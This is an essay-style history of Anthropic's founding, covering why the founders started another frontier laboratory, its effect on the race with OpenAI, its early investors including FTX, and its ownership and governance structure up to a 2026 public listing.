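On paper, being a public benefit corporation bound Anthropic's founders less tightly than OpenAI's structure did. OpenAI capped investors' returns and had a nonprofit board in charge, while a public benefit corporation needs neither. Amodei's experience with the Microsoft contract may help explain the choice. If he had concluded that a written promise depends on the people who carry it out, he would have cared more about who controlled the new company than about the wording of its charter. After 2021, Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial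 stake in the company and can choose most of its directors.

### A laboratory of fifty people

The founders first wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems. The name came from a fable at the start of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. In the fable, some sparrows decide that an owl would make their lives easier, and most of them fly off to find one before any of them has worked out how to tame it. According to 量子位, somebody else already owned the domain, so the founders settled on Anthropic, which means "relating to human beings".

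In a founding document from 2021, Amodei imagined a safety laboratory of about 50 very good people, half the size OpenAI had been in early 2019. But he also estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. To raise that much, the laboratory would need enormous investors or a great many customers, and the customers would need salespeople and support staff. Anthropic had about 160 employees by the summer of 2023 and thousands by the end of 2025.

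Anthropic's first research aims, announced with its funding in May 2021, were narrower: making large models more reliable, developing tools to interpret them, and building human feedback more closely into their development and use. The founders had worked on all of these at OpenAI. Amodei said that the company expected "to concentrate on research in the immediate term", which matches what the group had told OpenAI in December. But in the same statement he said that the goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them.

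### The case for another frontier laboratory

The founders feared powerful AI, but they started another company to build it. Their argument begins with the claim that such AI is coming whatever they do. The scaling research had persuaded them that models would keep improving with more computing power. "There's almost no end to this", Amodei said in an interview quoted by Contrary Research. The results were public, and OpenAI still had GPT-3 and Microsoft's money, so somebody else would have trained the next model if the founders had left the field.

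It is less clear how soon other companies would have built giant models. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3, without racing to build giant ones. In *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao argues that other companies and investors began investing heavily in scaling only after OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. She also reports that DeepMind put more resources into language models because of GPT-3. The founders had therefore helped to make their own premise true. That counts against what they did at OpenAI in 2019 and 2020, but less against what they did in 2021, when GPT-3 already existed and they could not undo that.

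The founders also believed that safety research needs the most capable models. Some failures do not appear in small models, and a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Amodei's team had used human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, but he told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values. Outsiders could send text to GPT-3 and read its answers, but they could not examine its internal workings, so a researcher like Olah needed to work at an organization that had the models.

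Only some safety research requires a leading model. Olah's Circuits project had made progress on image networks much smaller than GPT-3, and Christiano went on to do theoretical work without training any frontier model. The premise that safety research needs a leading model is also convenient for people who want to raise billions of dollars. Even where it holds, it shows only that safety researchers need access to such a model, which they could in principle get inside an existing laboratory. The founders had tried working inside one and thought it had failed.

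Amodei claims that a careful competitor can raise everyone's standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He gave interpretability as an example in his conversation with Lex Fridman. Anthropic worked on it when it had no commercial use, and other companies then took it up, partly to avoid losing researchers who cared about it. Safety policy followed a similar sequence. In September 2023 Anthropic published rules for holding back models that became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example probably helped, though the British government was pressing all three for such policies at the time.

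### Did it speed up the race?

Critics reply that even a careful new laboratory adds to the AI race, because it competes for researchers, chips and customers, and its rivals respond by moving faster. OpenAI's charter had promised to help a trustworthy rival in order to avoid such a race, but OpenAI showed no sign of helping Anthropic. Anthropic's founders also took a good part of OpenAI's safety staff with them, so if OpenAI was as careless as they thought, their departure may have made it more careless.

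The founders argue that staying out would not have stopped the race and would have left the frontier to people who cared less about safety. They could also keep up with the best models without always being the first to release them. An early example is the first version of Claude, which Anthropic trained in early 2022 and, by its own later account, kept from the public to do safety research.

The best evidence against them is OpenAI's rush to release ChatGPT, which Deepa Seetharaman and Echo Wang described in Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), reprinted with light edits by Daily Sabah. In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman told his staff to get a competing one ready as fast as they could. One person recalled thinking, "We got to ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Four people told the reporters that OpenAI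 had earlier considered releasing a chat assistant together with GPT-4 in March 2023.

If that is right, Anthropic's existence brought the industry's most important product launch forward by three or four months. Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time, but hearing that it might go on sale would have been enough to make Altman move sooner. Holding a model back does little to slow a race if competitors react to what a laboratory could release.

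Three or four months is a short time, and OpenAI already had two chat projects under way, so something like ChatGPT was coming anyway. But ChatGPT made Google and others hurry, so even a small change in its release date may have mattered more than it seems. The sources were anonymous, and "considered" may overstate how firm the March plan was.

OpenAI and Anthropic put pressure on each other. Seetharaman and Wang report that Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, around late 2024 because OpenAI had done well with them. A year later, an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, helped push OpenAI to put more into its own coding product and into selling to businesses. In both cases, the companies were copying each other's capabilities rather than safety practices.

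Daniela Amodei has acknowledged the worry. 龙 quotes her from Roose's article as wondering whether the company might accidentally make things worse, for instance by wrongly believing that it understands safety.

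## The first money: the 2021 Series A and the investors behind it

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, led Anthropic's first funding round despite sharing Daniela Amodei's worry that another competitor might speed everyone up. He was glad to see a laboratory that put safety first, but he also thought "this is proliferation", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*.

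Anthropic announced its Series A on 28 May 2021. It had raised $124 million from Tallinn, James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and others it did not name. The money would pay for "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand, and for prototypes of such systems. The sum was about an eighth of what Microsoft had promised OpenAI two years earlier, but it was large for a new company with no product.

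### Who they were

Tallinn had been worried about AI since March 2009, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the first people to warn that AI could wipe out humanity. Through MIRI he met Dario Amodei. He was also an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. Fortune (2020) lists MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the groups he gave to, and calls him an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor's more detailed account disputes that he backed OpenAI, reporting that he offered to pay for safety research there and met Amodei there regularly, but never put money in. When Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him immediately.

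Moskovitz co-founded Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which Holden Karnofsky helped to found and run. The organisation became the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI safety.

The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit interested in how new technologies might cause large-scale suffering, is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site.

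Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had a different kind of interest in AI risk. He had just chaired a US government commission on AI and national security that was at least as worried about losing to China as about losing control of the technology. McClave is by far the least known of the five, and any interest he had in AI risk before he invested is hard to trace.

None of the five was a conventional venture capital firm. Venture funds invest other people's money and have to return it, with a profit, within about ten years. Tallinn believes the founders did not want that pressure to shape their early strategy. He also thinks they could easily have raised the same amount from venture funds, perhaps at a higher valuation. If so, the founders chose investors who already agreed with them and may have accepted a lower valuation to have them. It also helped that the Amodeis already knew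 several rich people who were worried about AI.

### What the money bought

The often-repeated $550 million valuation for the round has no good source. At that valuation, the investors' $124 million would have bought about 22.5% of the company if the figure includes the new money (124/550), or about 18.4% if it doesn't (124/674).

Forge's *Anthropic stock* has better numbers, based on the company's filed certificates of incorporation. It lists 48,574,420 Series A shares at $2.57 each, or just under $125 million, and estimates that the company was worth $623 million afterwards, which gives the investors almost exactly 20%. They may have had slightly more, since a certificate records how many shares a company is allowed to issue, and Anthropic may not have issued all of them. Forge also names about a dozen other investors, including some venture funds. They could be Anthropic's "others", but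 lists like this often contain mistakes.

By Forge's account, the terms were standard. If Anthropic was sold or shut down, the Series A investors could either get their money back before ordinary shareholders received anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take a proportional share of the proceeds. There was no sign of a limit on how much they could make.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, after splitting every old share into ten. If the Series A shares converted at the same rate as its later preferred shares, each share bought for $2.57 in 2021 became ten shares worth $830 together, about 320 times the purchase price. All the Series A shares would have been worth around $40 billion. Under OpenAI's original cap, which limited investors' returns to 100 times their investment, about $28 billion of that would have gone to a nonprofit.

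Over the same period, the investors' stake in the company shrank from 20% to around 3%, because Anthropic kept issuing new shares to pay for computing power. Individual investors will have done better or worse than these averages, depending on when they sold.

### Karnofsky and the conflict of interest

Effective altruism was part of the founders' lives well before 2021. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Jared Kaplan recalls sharing a car with Dario Amodei when both were doctoral students, and spending the ride discussing which charities could do the most good. Semafor describes Amodei as a believer in effective altruism, but his sister told WIRED in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term.

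The closest tie was Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and that two of his housemates, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and also advised Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was still a director of OpenAI in late 2020, when his wife was leading the negotiations against it. He had good reason to stay out of the talks, whether or not he did. He left the board in 2021, citing the conflict with her new company.

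Anthropic's president was married to a man who helped run Open Philanthropy, whose main donor owned part of Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also funded many of the groups that study AI companies and advise governments on regulating them. Critics in Washington complained in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was helping to place AI advisers in congressional offices, and that the resulting laws might favour companies its backers had invested in.

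Strict rules would bind Anthropic too, which weakens the complaint. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy have also funded MIRI, which thinks nobody should be building these systems. But a donor can influence a field without asking for anything, because grantees may be reluctant to criticize a company the donor partly owns.

Karnofsky has usually responded by disclosing his marriage when he writes about AI companies. This lets readers discount his opinion of Anthropic, but it doesn't change his incentive. He joined Anthropic in 2025. According to Lichtenberg, the company's share register now includes about 264,500 options and stock units belonging to Daniela Amodei's spouse as part of her holding.

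Tallinn ran into the same problem when he tried to put someone independent on Anthropic's board. He did not want a seat himself, and argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who he felt shared his fears. Muehlhauser became a director and stayed until 2024. But while he was on the board he also worked at Open Philanthropy, which the husband of Anthropic's president helped to run, so outsiders would have had difficulty telling whether he was as independent as Tallinn hoped.

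### Should a worried person invest?

Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was "to displace money that doesn't care". If Anthropic would have raised the same $124 million without him, his investment doesn't make the company any bigger, but he can spend the profits from his shares on AI safety. He also gets some influence over the company, such as a say in who sits on the board.

The argument only works if Tallinn's money made little difference to how fast Anthropic grew. If the founders could not have raised it elsewhere, he helped create the extra competitor he was afraid of. He is sure they could have, and points out that other companies started by former OpenAI staff found venture capital. But those companies mostly raised smaller sums at the start, and Anthropic itself took most of its next round from another effective altruist. Venture firms did not invest in large numbers until 2023,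 after ChatGPT. It is impossible to say how much of this mix of investors was the founders' choice.

Tallinn concedes that having investors like him may have helped Anthropic recruit, as well as providing money, and that the approval his investment signalled made him hesitate. He talked to Yudkowsky about it around that time. Wei Dai, a cryptographer well known in the same circles, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to endorse its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn accepts this as a fair criticism of his own choice, but it is not obvious to him that the world would be better if he had declined.

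By 2023 he had lost confidence in the wider strategy. "Plan A failed," he told Semafor, after Anthropic and other laboratories he had backed did not sign an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its rivals, but he wasn't sure anyone should be doing what it did. He wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train new models.

Moskovitz has gone further in separating himself from the company. He had been a non-voting observer at board meetings. Early in 2025, he and Tuna moved their whole stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally, according to a November 2026 *New York Times* article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing",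 and that Anthropic and everyone else at the frontier should slow down.

The transfer addresses the suspicion that Moskovitz wants to get richer. It doesn't fully resolve the conflict of interest, since a nonprofit holding billions of dollars of Anthropic shares can give away more if the price goes up. Tallinn's giving, by his own account, also grows with his wealth. The IPO has spread this problem to many more people, because charities, including some that work on AI safety, now hope for donations from Anthropic's staff. The journalist Alex Shultz objects to the new fortunes for a different reason. He complains in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026) that they give too much money to a movement he considers strange.

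### Bankman-Fried's half-billion

In April 2022 Anthropic announced a Series B of $580 million. It had around 40 people at the time and planned to spend the money on "large-scale experimental infrastructure", the computing needed to study the safety of very large models. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. He was an effective altruist too, and said he had gone into finance to give his money away. Two of the other five named investors were his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh. The remaining three, Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had also invested in the Series A.

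FTX invested about $500 million in the Series B, four times the entire Series A and roughly 70% of everything Anthropic had raised in its first two rounds. The shares had no votes, so FTX gained almost no control. Forge puts the price at $11.23 a share, more than four times the price a year earlier. At that price, $500 million bought about 44.5 million shares, or around an eighth of the company. Forge's total for the Series B is larger, at $981.5 million, probably because it includes shares that Google bought at the same price early in 2023.

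FTX collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic kept the investment, and FTX's bankruptcy estate kept the shares until 2024, when it sold them in two batches for about $1.3 billion, which helped repay FTX's customers. That total fits Forge's figures well, because Anthropic was then selling new shares at $30, and 44.5 million shares at that price would cost $1.34 billion. At the 2026 flotation price, the same stake would have been worth about $37 billion.

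The founders had been careful about where their first money came from, and Bankman-Fried would have looked suitable by the same test because he was rich, worried about AI and moved in the same circles. He was dishonest despite sharing those beliefs, but his shares carried no votes, so his downfall gave nobody else a say in how Anthropic was run.

### What the founders kept

The seven co-founders have almost equal stakes, which is unusual. In Lichtenberg's table of holdings in September 2026, Tom Brown had the most, with 244 million shares, and Sam McCandlish the fewest, with 232 million. Dario Amodei came sixth, but he would be first if the table included 4.6 million shares he had put into donor-advised funds, whose money can go only to charity. He still votes those shares. Ben Mann's holding is not public.

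An equal split made sense for people who had just left a company whose leaders fought over rank and credit. Together the seven own about 10% of Anthropic. If they already held the same number of shares after the Series A, adjusted for the share split, they would have owned nearly 70% of the company at that point.

All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, a stake Pollard values at $112 billion at the flotation price. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that the promise is voluntary and not legally binding. Each founder also sold about $280 million of shares in the flotation. If they keep the promise, each will still have around $4 billion at that week's prices.

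The founders gave up much less control than ownership. Just before the flotation on 19 November 2026, Anthropic was due to issue a single Class F share to a company owned by the seven of them. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, however many other shares exist, but gives no right to profits. The public's Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9%. Amazon and Google, which own far more of Anthropic than the founders do, hold shares with no general vote.

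The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the Class T directors, who hold four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The general vote, in which the founders can outvote everyone else, elects the other three directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, doubts that this arrangement will restrain the founders much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will really run the company only once enough of the founders have left.
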